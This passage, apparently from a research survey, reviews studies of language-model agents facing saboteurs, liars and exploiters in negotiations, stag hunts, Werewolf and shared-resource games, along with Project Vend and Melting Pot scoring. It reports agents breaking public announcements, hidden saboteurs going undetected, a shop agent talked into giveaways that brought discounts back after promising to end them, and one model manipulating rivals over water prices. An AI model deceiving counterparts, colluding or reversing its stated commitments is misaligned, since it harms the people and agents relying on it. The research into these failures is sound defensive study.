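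### The trust-agreement gap

Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of the scores the trust-agreement gap:

gap = the highest agreement rate the model could reach with its scores − the rate it does reach

The highest rate is the maximum over all possible instructions about how to use the scores, with the model and the scores held fixed. Nobody can try every instruction, but any instruction that raises the rate gives a lower bound on the gap.

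To measure this directly, the researchers used a replay in which they took the scores that Grok agents had formed without guidance and gave them, game by game, to Grok agents with guidance. Simply comparing agents with and without guidance would mix in another effect, because guidance also changes how the games go and so which scores the agents form. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5 to 66 per cent for the beta scores, from 37 to 65 for the rubric and from 45 to 61.5 for free-form scores. The gap was therefore at least 30.5, 28 and 16.5 points. With two hard bargainers, the increases were only 3.5 to 8 points and could have been due to chance.

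The 30.5-point gain overstates how much having scores helps agents. Agents with beta scores and no guidance had done 10 points worse than agents with no scores, so the replay improved on agents with no scores by 20.5 points.

The last two rows of the table test whether guidance instead works by making agents more willing to settle, whatever their scores are. With every score fixed at 0.5, guidance lowered agreement in three of the four cases. Random scores, which differ between counterparts but carry no information about them, changed agreement by −3 to +10 points, and none of these changes was significant. Accurate scores therefore matter, but they may not explain the whole effect. Grok's largest gain was 23 points, and guidance with random scores produced a 10-point gain in the same setting, so about 13 points clearly depend on accurate scores.

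### Why honest parties sank acceptable deals

The parties came within one vote of a deal in about 90 per cent of the failed Gemini games with trust scores and two hard bargainers, and in up to 48 per cent of the corresponding failed Grok games. In these games, an honest party proposed terms that met every honest party's minimum, but one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected them.

Some of these voters expected the saboteur to reject the proposal and wrongly concluded that the deal was already lost. One agent predicted "failure regardless of my vote." A deal survives one rejection but not two. If Ana proposes a deal and votes for it, the saboteur rejects it and two others accept, the remaining party decides the outcome. The more certain an honest party is that the saboteur will reject, the more its own vote matters. Deciding voters recognised this in only 0.8 per cent of cases.

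Other rejections were ordinary haggling, which the prompts had asked the hard bargainers to do. One agent rejected an acceptable deal because round 8 of 15 seemed too early to settle. Waiting for better terms can make sense when all parties are honest, but here it meant the saboteur got the second rejection it needed without persuading anyone.

Given the same trust scores, Grok's hard bargainers were more willing to settle when they also received guidance. When they settled, the share that argued the saboteur would keep blocking rose from 35 per cent without guidance to 62 per cent with it. Gemini ignored its trust scores or set them aside in 74 to 94 per cent of deciding rejections, compared with 10 to 16 per cent for Grok.

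Proposers used the trust scores more than voters did. They tried to build a deal that could pass without the saboteur in at most 13 per cent of proposals when they had no scores, and in 41 to 52 per cent when they had scores and guidance.

Sarker and colleagues tested a single saboteur that didn't adapt to the scores. A saboteur that compromised in minor games to build trust would be harder to detect, and telling agents to rely on their scores could then help it.

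### Knowing what the other side wants

A similar gap appears when neither side is hostile. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B bargain over a car, with ten terms to agree on, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked summary of what the other side cared about. A good negotiator would use this summary to give way on terms that matter little to itself and demand something valuable in return.

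The table gives average results on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is a side's ideal contract. Each row covers 100 negotiations.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got worse. The seller's decline is small enough to be chance, but the information clearly didn't help the seller. The buyer's gain is also uncertain, because the averages may cover only completed deals, as they do in the paper's other experiment. If so, each failed deal should count as 0. The buyer's average then barely changes when the seller has the information, from 0.57 to 0.56, and the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31.

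By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70 per cent of the priorities that informed buyers attributed to the seller were correct. But when agents moved an offer towards what the other side wanted, they usually gained nothing on their own main priorities in the same offer, and the better-informed side tended to get the least in return. Sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers that didn't.

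The final price depended much more on the first price named than on how much either side cared about price. A hostile counterpart could exploit this just by making an extreme opening offer, and the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained did open very low.

Cosentino and colleagues also tried a template that required both agents to name something to concede and something to demand in return before each offer. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and the deals were no more efficient. TASMAN's guidance worked better with Grok, perhaps because an agent there only had to decide whether to accept a deal, while a car buyer has to coordinate concessions over many turns.

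### Trust that measures honesty instead of harm

An agent can also record the wrong thing. In *When Agents Lie*, published in July 2026, groups of five agents played ten rounds of several games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced a move, and then made its real choice. Afterwards, it gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short note, which went into its next planning prompt. In the games where agents broke the most announcements, over 90 per cent of the breaks were already in their private plans.

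One game was the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each earns 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. Each person always earns more by ordering the expensive meal, because the others cover most of the extra cost.

A single Llama 4 Maverick agent averaged 0.82 points when it played with four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37. With four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Both gaps lasted all ten rounds. The payoffs imply that the GPT-5.2 and Claude agents ordered the expensive meal almost every time, and that Llama still ordered the cheap one in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 per cent with Claude. Llama could have earned 2 points a round by always ordering the expensive meal.

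The paper attributes Llama's losses to a tendency to treat announcements as commitments, which the other two models treat as non-binding. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, which supports this explanation. But the explanation is less certain than the losses themselves, because in groups made up only of Llama agents, the agents broke 98.4 per cent of their own announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one.

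A problem with the trust scores is that they can rise without any increase in cooperation. In groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2, both models ordered the expensive meal in every round, so everyone earned 2 points. At first, about nine in ten announcements were false promises to order the cheap meal. By the fourth round, all the agents truthfully announced the expensive meal, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0. An exploiter that is open about its demands could earn high trust in the same way.

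### A shop that kept giving discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested a Claude model by having it run a small shop in Anthropic's office for months. Anthropic ran the test with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with real customers by chat. The first phase used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had tools for keeping notes. Staff talked it into many discounts and some free goods, including a tungsten cube.

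An employee pointed out to the agent that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Anthropic reports that the agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that the agent's training to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent now had a customer database, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

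A second agent, acting as chief executive, had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop even more than discounts. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. The staff who were the shop's customers had also grown tired of asking for deals, which may explain some of the improvement.

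A required check before each quote works even if the agent has forgotten why it matters, whereas the earlier promise to stop discounts depended on the agent applying it to each new customer. But checks only cover the cases someone anticipated. In the second phase, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive. The agent believed this, then confused the name with the job and announced that a member of staff had become its chief executive.

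Anthropic later let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the setups from both phases. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

Newer models may respond faster, at least when the harm is obvious. In *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, Сизов (2026) describes a July 2026 simulation by Andon Labs in which models ran competing vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell water below $2.15 and then charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day it accused Sol of manipulation and cut its own price to $2.14. This is a single anecdote, and suddenly losing all sales is much easier to act on than a suspicion about why somebody voted no.

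### Keeping a record of results

In *TradeWar*, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) built an agent that judges counterparts by what happens after a deal. In their simulation, six countries negotiate tariffs and shares of trade, and a signed deal may yield less than promised. The agent keeps a profile of each counterpart's trustworthiness, predictability and readiness to concede. A country that delivers too little on a signed deal gets a lower reliability rating, however friendly its messages were. The agent's planner then asks that country for less or turns to another one.

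Over 20 successive simulations with GPT-4o-mini, the score for the agent's economies rose from 58.2 to 73.2 out of 100. The score for a version with the same components but no memory carried over between simulations rose from 58.4 to 65.2.

The 8-point difference at the end suggests that remembering results helped, but the full agent carried over past deals and strategy notes as well as profiles, so we can't tell how much the profiles contributed. No country in the simulation was a saboteur, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the agent and the simulation together, which may favour the agent.

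### Simulating the counterpart before acting

Another remedy makes the agent use its record before every message. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, a February 2026 study from Google, the agent goes through four steps at each turn:

1. A second model reads the transcripts of earlier negotiations, summarises how the counterpart behaves and plays its part.
2. The agent drafts five strategies and a next message for each.
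3. For each message, the agent and the second model play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The agent sends the message that earned it the most in simulation.

This adapts fictitious play, an old method in which a player assumes its opponent will keep choosing each move at the same rate as before, then picks the best reply.

The researchers tested it in repeated sales in which the buyer could pay up to 63 and the item cost the seller 43, leaving 20 points to divide. The counterpart was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also saw the full history. The table shows how much each method added to the agent's ordinary result.

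| Agent | Role | More reasoning | Simulation within one reply | Separate model of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Buyer | +2.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Seller | −1.5 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3 | Buyer | −0.4 | +2.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3 | Seller | +11.2 | +11.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | Buyer | not tested | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | Seller | not tested | +5.3 | +14.7 |

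The separate model did best in every row, but most of these figures have margins of 1 to 3 points, so its advantage over more reasoning could be chance when Claude is the buyer. If the gains are in points, the ordinary Qwen3 seller must have earned almost nothing, which left a lot of room for improvement.

The method depends on how well the second model predicts the counterpart. Suppose it expects offers A and B each to succeed half the time, when A really succeeds 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. Each prediction is off by 10 percentage points, but an agent that picks B is 20 points less likely to succeed than if it had picked A. The paper proves that the loss grows in proportion to the prediction errors, although its formula omits this factor of two. When the second model is unsure, it is also prompted to expect a response that favours the agent. This encourages the agent to try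 new offers, but could make a risky concession to an exploiter look safe.

In simple games, fictitious play with some added randomness is guaranteed in theory to earn, on average over the long run, nearly as much as the best single move would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. This limits what an exploiter can take, but it doesn't account for how the opponent would have responded to different play. In the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting meets the guarantee even against tit-for-tat, because defecting is the better reply to any fixed list of moves. An agent with this guarantee can therefore still lose cooperation, though simulation didn't seem to cause that loss in the experiments. In a second game, where two agents traded resources, their combined gain was largest when both used the method.

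### Adopting a new rule only if it pays

An agent that rewrites its strategy after every bad result can also make things worse, because the result may have been bad luck. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* introduced OASE in August 2026, a method that tests each revision before adopting it. An agent keeps up to five written rules, such as "bid 90 per cent of what the item is worth to you". After each generation of 20 games, an editing model suggests four revisions. The agent compares each revision with its current rules in 64 pairs of simulated games. Both games in a pair have the same chance events and the same past opponents. The agent adopts a revision only if the average gain is at least 0.005, on a scale where the most valuable item is worth 1.

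Pairing the games matters because luck can easily hide a small improvement. In the auction experiment, pairing halved the variance of the estimated gain, so the agent needed about half as many simulations for the same precision.

In that experiment, four bidders, all running on Qwen3.5-397B, competed for an item. Each had a private value for it between 0 and 1, and the winner paid its own bid. In equilibrium, each bids 75 per cent of its value, so a bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.60. Under the starting rule, it would bid 0.72, which wins more often but leaves a profit of only 0.08 if it wins.

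| Result after 15 generations | OASE | Revising after every generation |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions adopted per generation, four agents together | 0.78 | 3.98 |
| Average distance from equilibrium bids | 0.057 | 0.133 |
| Extra profit found by a search for a better strategy | 0.010 | 0.049 |

The last row is the closest to a measure of exploitability. By that measure, a better strategy could gain about a fifth as much when agents used OASE as when they used the other method. In a second game, where four firms chose how much to produce, the two methods differed much less, ending 0.065 and 0.077 from equilibrium. The study didn't test OASE without its adoption threshold, so it can't show that adopting fewer revisions caused the improvement.

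The opponents in both games were ordinary competitors seeking profit. OASE's simulations also need a copy of each opponent's past rules, which a hostile counterpart wouldn't provide. An agent could use a simulated counterpart instead, but errors in that simulation would affect which rules the agent adopted for every later meeting.

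## What one hostile member does to cooperation in a group

An agent that stops cooperating in response to a hostile counterpart hurts that counterpart and perhaps itself, but in a group of more than two it also hurts members who did nothing wrong. If the group needs every member's help, one agent protecting itself can end cooperation for the whole group.

### The stag hunt

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described the problem in 1755, in a passage that *Evolutionary games on graphs* quotes. A group of hunters can catch a deer only if each man stays at his post. If one of them leaves to chase a passing hare, the others lose the deer. The stag hunt game is based on this story, and in it each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare, and a hare to nothing.

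In a stag hunt, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by betraying a group that is cooperating. Everyone hunting the stag is a Nash equilibrium, but so is everyone hunting hares, and players can get stuck in the second, worse equilibrium if they doubt that the others will hunt the stag. Suppose a successful stag hunt pays each of four players 10 points, a hare always pays 3, and hunting the stag pays 0 if anyone else hunts a hare. Hunting the stag is then worthwhile for a player if the chance that all three others will do the same is at least 30 per cent. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to hunt the stag, each must be about 67 per cent likely to do so, because 0.67<sup>3</sup> is roughly 0.3. In a group of ten with the same payoffs, each must be about 87 per cent likely to do so.

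Suppose that Dana hunts a hare once, and Ana responds by hunting a hare in the next round. If Dana has already gone back to the stag, Ana's response costs Dana 10 points, but it also costs Ben and Carl 10 points each and Ana herself 7. If Dana keeps hunting hares, she gets 3 points whatever Ana does, so the response doesn't punish her.

### Promising "stag" and hunting a hare

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested language models in this four-player game. In each of five rounds, every agent broadcast one word and then chose what to hunt. Agents could see all earlier words, choices and payoffs. In the main group, each agent ran on a different model (Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B or DeepSeek-V3) and was instructed to maximise its own score. In some trials, a script took over one or two of the agents and always broadcast "stag" but hunted a hare.

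The table shows the percentage of honest agents that hunted the stag in each round, averaged over 20 trials, and their average payoff.

| Liars | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 85 | 8.0 |
| One | 98 | 43 | 43 | 27 | 38 | 1.5 |
| Two | 100 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 33 | 1.7 |

The hunt succeeded in 77 per cent of rounds when the group had no liars. It never succeeded with one or more liars, and could not have, because the game requires all four players to cooperate.

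In one trial with a single liar, Agent 2 broadcast "stag" in round one but took a hare, getting 3 points while the others got 0. In round two, Mixtral wrote in its reasoning that Agent 2 was the traitor and was promising "stag" again, and that the hunt needed all four players. Mixtral took the hare and never chose the stag again.

Mixtral was right to give up on the stag. If one member never helps, hunting the stag earns 0 points whatever the other two do, and hunting a hare earns 3, so the hare is the best response. An agent that hunts the stag once and then switches to hares earns 12 points in five rounds, or 2.4 a round. Mixtral and DeepSeek, which switched for good in every trial, averaged 2.42. Qwen and Llama mostly kept trying for the stag and averaged 0.45. Group cooperation ended because the game's threshold requires every member to help, and the agents that gave up on it were reasoning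 well.

El Mir and colleagues repeated the test with two other line-ups of four models. The next table combines all three.

| Model | Trials in which it switched to hares for good |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 45 of 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34 of 34 |
| GPT-4o | 27 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 of 44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 13 |

GPT-4o's total includes 12 trials in which it hunted hares from the start, before anyone had betrayed it. Qwen made the opposite mistake of trusting for too long. In the last round of one trial, after four failed hunts, it took the others' repeated friendly words as a sign of growing trust and hunted the stag again. This didn't help the others either, because a failed stag hunt benefits nobody. GPT-4o's behavior, at least, also depends on the group. In groups of five or six, it switched for good in only 10 of 27 trials.

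The honest agents lost more by giving up on the stag when the liar hunted hares only half the time, at random. If all three had kept hunting the stag, each would have averaged 5 points a round, compared with 3 for hunting a hare. They averaged 2.37, because by round two only 62 per cent of them were still hunting the stag. No honest agent could have fixed this alone, because at that rate the other two would both hunt the stag only about 38 per cent of the time, and the liar would join them in only half of those rounds.

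### Messages that some agents cannot see

El Mir and colleagues also limited which agents' words each agent could see. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In a star, the agent at the hub saw every word, and the others saw only the hub's. The table shows how often all four agents hunted the stag when there was no liar.

| Structure | Agents told about the limits | Agents not told |
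|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees every word | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

The paper concludes that cooperation collapses because agents worry about what they can't see, since the missing information itself did little harm. This worry is probably part of the cause, but the prompt for agents told about the limits on what they could see also asked them to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. That question can't explain the whole collapse, because it also appeared when every word was visible, but it may well have made agents more suspicious once some words really were hidden.

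Adding one liar to the star network reduced the honest agents' stag hunting to 13 per cent when the liar was the hub and 28 per cent when it wasn't, compared with 50 per cent when every agent saw every message. The honest agents earned more in the star, 2.6 and 2.2 points a round respectively instead of 1.5, because they wasted fewer rounds on a hunt that could not succeed. El Mir and colleagues nevertheless describe the lower rate of stag hunting as worse damage.

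### Room for an absent member

If a group has *N* members and needs *M* of them to cooperate, it can succeed without *N* − *M* members, provided that all the others cooperate. A unanimity rule therefore allows for no uncooperative members, while the four-of-five rule in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations allowed for one.

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, ran a stag hunt that needed three hunters out of five. They used seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and each group consisted of copies of one model. Software reversed the choices of some agents, and the others saw only the reversed choices. With one reversed agent, 97 per cent of hunts succeeded, and with four, 12 per cent did. Most of that fall came directly from the reversals, since 78 per cent of the hunts with four reversed agents would have succeeded on the agents' original choices. Unlike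 El Mir and colleagues' prompt, this one asked agents to help the group coordinate, so the two studies' success rates aren't directly comparable.

Lowering the number of cooperators a group needs can bring back the temptation to let others do the work. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) analyses games in which cooperation is costly but everyone shares the benefit. If every member must cooperate to produce the benefit, the game resembles a two-player stag hunt. If fewer are needed, a member gains by cooperating only when the group would otherwise be one cooperator short.

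Groups that do only the minimum can fail even when nobody is hostile. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players with 40 units each had ten rounds to put a total of 120 units into a common pool. If they fell short, they risked losing everything they had kept. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents almost always contributed exactly 2 units each per round and never missed the target. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round, when the others could no longer make up the difference.

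Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents could make up for the same partner's missing contribution of 2 units. On their own, they contributed about 20.9 units each instead of 20, a surplus of about 5 units across six players. Grok 4.20 agents also made up for it, but they contributed so much that each could expect to end a game among its own copies with only 5 units, compared with 20 for Gemini. Haiku's small surplus protected the group at little loss to its members, whereas Grok's extra contributions exceeded what they could have saved.

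### Benefits that nobody can withhold

Free-riders do well when a group can't exclude them from the benefits of its work. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, instructed some Gemma 3 12B agents to deceive others for their own gain. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a deceiver averaged 1.69 points a round against an ordinary agent, while two ordinary agents averaged 2.33 with each other. The deceiver scored lower because the ordinary agent could stop cooperating with it.

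In a four-player game, each agent either harvested apples or cleaned up the waste that would otherwise ruin the harvest. All harvesters shared the apples, whether or not they had ever cleaned. The table shows average payoffs per round for one deceiver among three benevolent agents.

| | Deceiver | Each benevolent agent | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| With messages | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |

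Messages raised the group's total payoff but lowered the payoffs of its honest members. Deceivers had pledged to clean in 43 per cent of the rounds in which they harvested, and the other members cleaned more often than they did without messages. An honest agent could punish a deceiver only by letting the waste build up for everyone.

The damage can also be permanent. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) put one uncooperative agent among four that shared a resource such as a fishery. Groups of cooperative GPT-5-mini agents always kept the resource going for all 12 rounds. With one uncooperative member, only a fifth of groups did, and the resource lasted 6 rounds on average. Some weaker models often exhausted it even when every agent was cooperative.

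### Whether people or language models recover better

A group may lose some cooperation after an attack and then rebuild it. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 agents on cooperative resilience, a group's ability to maintain or restore its collective welfare when something disrupts it.

Players tried to collect as many apples as possible from six trees. Apples grew back faster when more remained, and a tree disappeared for good when somebody took its last apple. A bot harvested without restraint throughout. One to three sudden shocks also each removed an average of 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the apples, though never from a tree with only one left. The GPT-4 agents reflected on each episode and carried lessons into the next.

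The researchers tracked the number of apples, the number of surviving trees, how equally players shared the harvest and how long players waited between apples. For each of these measures, they computed

score = (*t* + *F* × *d* + *R* × *r*) / (*t* + *d* + *r*)

Here *t* is the number of steps before the disruption, *d* the number from the disruption to the worst point, and *r* the number from there to the end. *F* and *R* are the measure's average levels during the decline and the recovery, as fractions of an undisturbed baseline. The paper gives *F* and *R* as totals over time, but an undisturbed group would then not score 1, so they are presumably averages. If the disruption comes at step 50 of 250, the worst point is at step 100, *F* is 0.8 and *R* is 0.6, then the score is (50 + 40 + 90) / 250, or 0.72.

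A harmonic mean combines the four scores, so one very low score pulls down the result. If three scores are 1 and the fourth is 0.25, the harmonic mean is 0.57, while an ordinary average would be 0.81.

People recovered better than the GPT-4 agents, and their resilience stayed high as the shocks got worse. Talking to each other improved it only slightly. Without messages, the GPT-4 agents' resilience fell sharply in the harsher conditions. Messages helped them considerably, but they still did worse than people and did badly under the most severe shocks. People probably did better partly because they tended to leave the last apple on a tree, while the GPT-4 agents took it.

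This comparison measures more than recovery because the researchers used one baseline for all groups. A group that overharvests even in calm conditions gets a low score even if its recovery was not poor. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and nobody has shown that the gap persists with current models.

Equality fell slightly when players could talk. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suspect this was because players kept the bot away from the trees, a response that would have hurt only the bot. They inferred this from the harvest figures and did not measure it directly.

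### A saboteur that nobody identifies

An adversary can harm a group without persuading it of anything. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to agree on a number when none of them cared which. Groups often failed even without hostile members. A few hostile members made failure more common, mostly because the talks stalled and rarely because the group settled on a bad value.

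Sabotage is harder to respond to when the saboteur's choices stay hidden. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, July 2026) studied Werewolf, a game in which two secret werewolves try to eliminate six villagers. At night, the werewolves pick a victim, a villager called the seer learns one player's role, and another called the doctor protects someone. By day, the players talk and then vote on whom to exile. The researchers secretly changed one player's goal. A selfish player cared only about its own survival, and a saboteur wanted its own side to lose. They tested Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini, with 30 games per condition.

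With everyone loyal, the village won about 71 per cent of games. One selfish member on the village side lowered this by about 14 percentage points on average, although most of the individual drops could be due to chance. Saboteurs did more harm, especially in powerful roles, and in the worst case a disloyal seer lowered the village's win rate by 57 points. A selfish doctor did more damage than a selfish member in any other role. With Llama, the village won 67 per cent of games when the doctor was loyal, 40 per cent when the doctor was selfish and 30 per cent when the doctor was a saboteur. Qwen's doctors protected themselves 6 per cent of the time when loyal and 38 per cent when selfish.

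Twice a day, the researchers asked the other players whether anyone was secretly pursuing a goal that didn't fit their role, and more than 90 per cent of the time they said no. The disloyal players' private reasoning and votes had changed, but their public messages were almost the same. Votes stayed secret for the whole game, so the others never saw the clearest evidence. By contrast, El Mir and colleagues' agents saw every choice after each round and could identify the liar immediately.

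### Responses aimed at the attacker alone

Knowing who the attacker is helps an agent only if it can act against that member without affecting the rest. In El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt, the agents knew who the liar was, but they could only hunt stag with the group or hunt hare alone, so they couldn't stop cooperating with the liar without also abandoning everyone else. The agents in Jung and colleagues' small societies couldn't recognise a member who had already offended in an earlier episode.

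Research on learning agents other than language models shows what a more precise response can achieve. In *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies*, Kretchmer and Crandall evolved simple programs to play a game in which ten players each start with a popularity of 100. In every round, a player divides its tokens between those it keeps for defence, those it gives to chosen players and those it uses to attack chosen players. Two of the ten players were thieves that always attacked the same weak victim together.

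| Partners during training | Tokens kept | Tokens given away | Final popularity | Thieves nearly eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen programs | 81% | 18% | 81 | 96% |
| Copies of the same program | 44% | 52% | 149 | 93% |

Both kinds of program defeated the thieves, but the programs trained with random partners did so by hoarding, which also deprived their friends. The programs trained with copies of themselves spent about 4 per cent of their tokens on attacks and kept giving to everyone else. Letting these programs exchange messages raised their final popularity to 181. However, they often failed against programs that imitated human players, some of which cooperated until they were powerful and then attacked.

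Language-model agents can be reluctant to exclude a member they can identify. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents that shared a resource voted on laws, including some that exiled a member. When the ballot showed who would be affected, approval was 52 percentage points lower for removing an agent than for protecting one. This gap shrank by 84 per cent when the law took effect later and the ballot named nobody, even though two thirds of the voters mentioned the removal in their reasons. A group might therefore adopt a rule for expelling cheats more easily before it has a particular cheat in mind. A saboteur could also exploit delayed laws, because agents approved ones that would remove themselves as readily as laws that would remove a stranger.

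## How robustness to exploitation is measured across many partners and settings

A company that releases an agent can't choose whom the agent will meet, so it learns fairly little from testing the agent against one saboteur in one game. Researchers therefore run an agent with many partners in many settings and combine the results into a score. Some score an agent as robust if it does well on average with strangers, while others require that no partner be able to take much from it.

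These two standards can produce very different results. When most partners are friendly, an agent's average score depends little on whether it can defend itself. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of ten partners, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Nine partners play tit-for-tat and one always defects. Always-cooperate earns 30 points with each of the nine and 0 with the defector, an average of 27. Tit-for-tat earns 30 with each of the nine and 9 with the defector, an average of 27.9. The averages differ by about 3 per cent, even though the defector scores 50 points against always-cooperate and only 14 against tit-for-tat.

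### Melting Pot and unfamiliar partners

Much of this kind of testing goes back to Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the tests to identify agents that do well only with the partners they trained with. The agents were small neural networks that saw a simple game world as an image and learned by reinforcement learning, without using language.

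Each Melting Pot test combines a "substrate" (the environment, including its map, rules and rewards) with a background population of partners. Developers can train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents never meet the background population before the test. If an agent does worse in the test than in training, the unfamiliar partners are the likely reason, since the environment is the same.

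Leibo and colleagues compare the problem to that of a self-driving car company, which doesn't know whether its cars will be a small part of the traffic or most of it. Melting Pot therefore has two modes: resident mode, where the tested agents are the majority and a few unfamiliar agents join them, and visitor mode, where the unfamiliar agents are the majority. The score is the average payoff of the tested agents alone. The 2021 version also had a universalisation test, in which every player was a copy of the same agent.

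The researchers mostly use resident mode to see whether a group's cooperation survives a few outsiders, and visitor mode to see whether an agent can fit in with others' conventions. Either mode can also test resistance to exploiters if the strangers are hostile. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and one of its games, Territory, illustrates this. Players earn rewards by painting walls in their own colour, and a player hit twice by another's beam is out for good. In one version, nine players start in separate rooms.

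| Strangers | Resident mode: eight tested agents, one stranger | Visitor mode: one tested agent, eight strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressors | Can the group hold off one invader? | Can a lone agent defend itself on every side? |
| Bots that do nothing | Does the group start fighting over the unclaimed walls? | Does the agent notice that it can take nearly everything? |

Both tests in the first row measure resistance to attack. The bottom-right test rewards an agent for taking over its helpless neighbours' territory, so an agent with a high average across all four tests might be one that nobody would want as a partner.

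The average in resident mode can also hide a large loss to one agent. Suppose each of eight residents would earn 10 points, and the invader eliminates one of them at the start. The average falls to 8.75 if the victim's walls go unused. It falls by less if other residents take over those walls, which become free once their owner is eliminated. The average then stays high even though the victim earns nothing. This matters more to eight customers who each rely on one agent than to a company that runs all eight.

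### What the Melting Pot scores can hide

Leibo and colleagues trained selfish agents on their own rewards and prosocial agents on the rewards of the whole group. In the stag hunt, two of the three types of prosocial agent did about as well as their selfish counterparts in training, but scored closer to random play in the tests. The researchers explain that these agents had only learned to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Piche and colleagues' cooperators failed in the same way four years later. In both studies, the agents' scores with each other did not reveal the problem.

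A year later, Agapiou and colleagues found that prosocial agents did best in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Both the agents and the scenarios had changed, so it isn't clear which change reversed the result. Training on shared rewards may not always produce an exploitable agent, or the new strangers may have been worse at exploiting one.

Payoffs in different games aren't comparable, so Melting Pot rescales them:

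score = (agent's payoff − lowest payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

An agent that moves at random usually gets the lowest payoff, and an agent trained directly on the test scenario usually gets the highest. Melting Pot calls the trained agent an "exploiter", but it learns to exploit the strangers in the scenario and never meets the agent under test. Its payoff is a rough estimate of the best any agent could do there, not a measure of how much an attacker could take from the tested agent.

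In more than ten scenarios, this specially trained agent did no better than random play. One of them was a test of self-defence, the version of Territory in which a lone agent visits four aggressors, so scores on that test are among the least informative. Without a good upper limit, a mediocre agent can get a high score just by doing better than other weak agents, and Agapiou and colleagues warn that scores in such cases look artificially high.

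A lower limit that is too low causes a similar problem. In the game Coins, random play earned a large negative payoff, so every other agent looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. If random play earned −100 and the best agent earned 5, an agent that earned 0 would get a normalized score of 100/105, or about 0.95.

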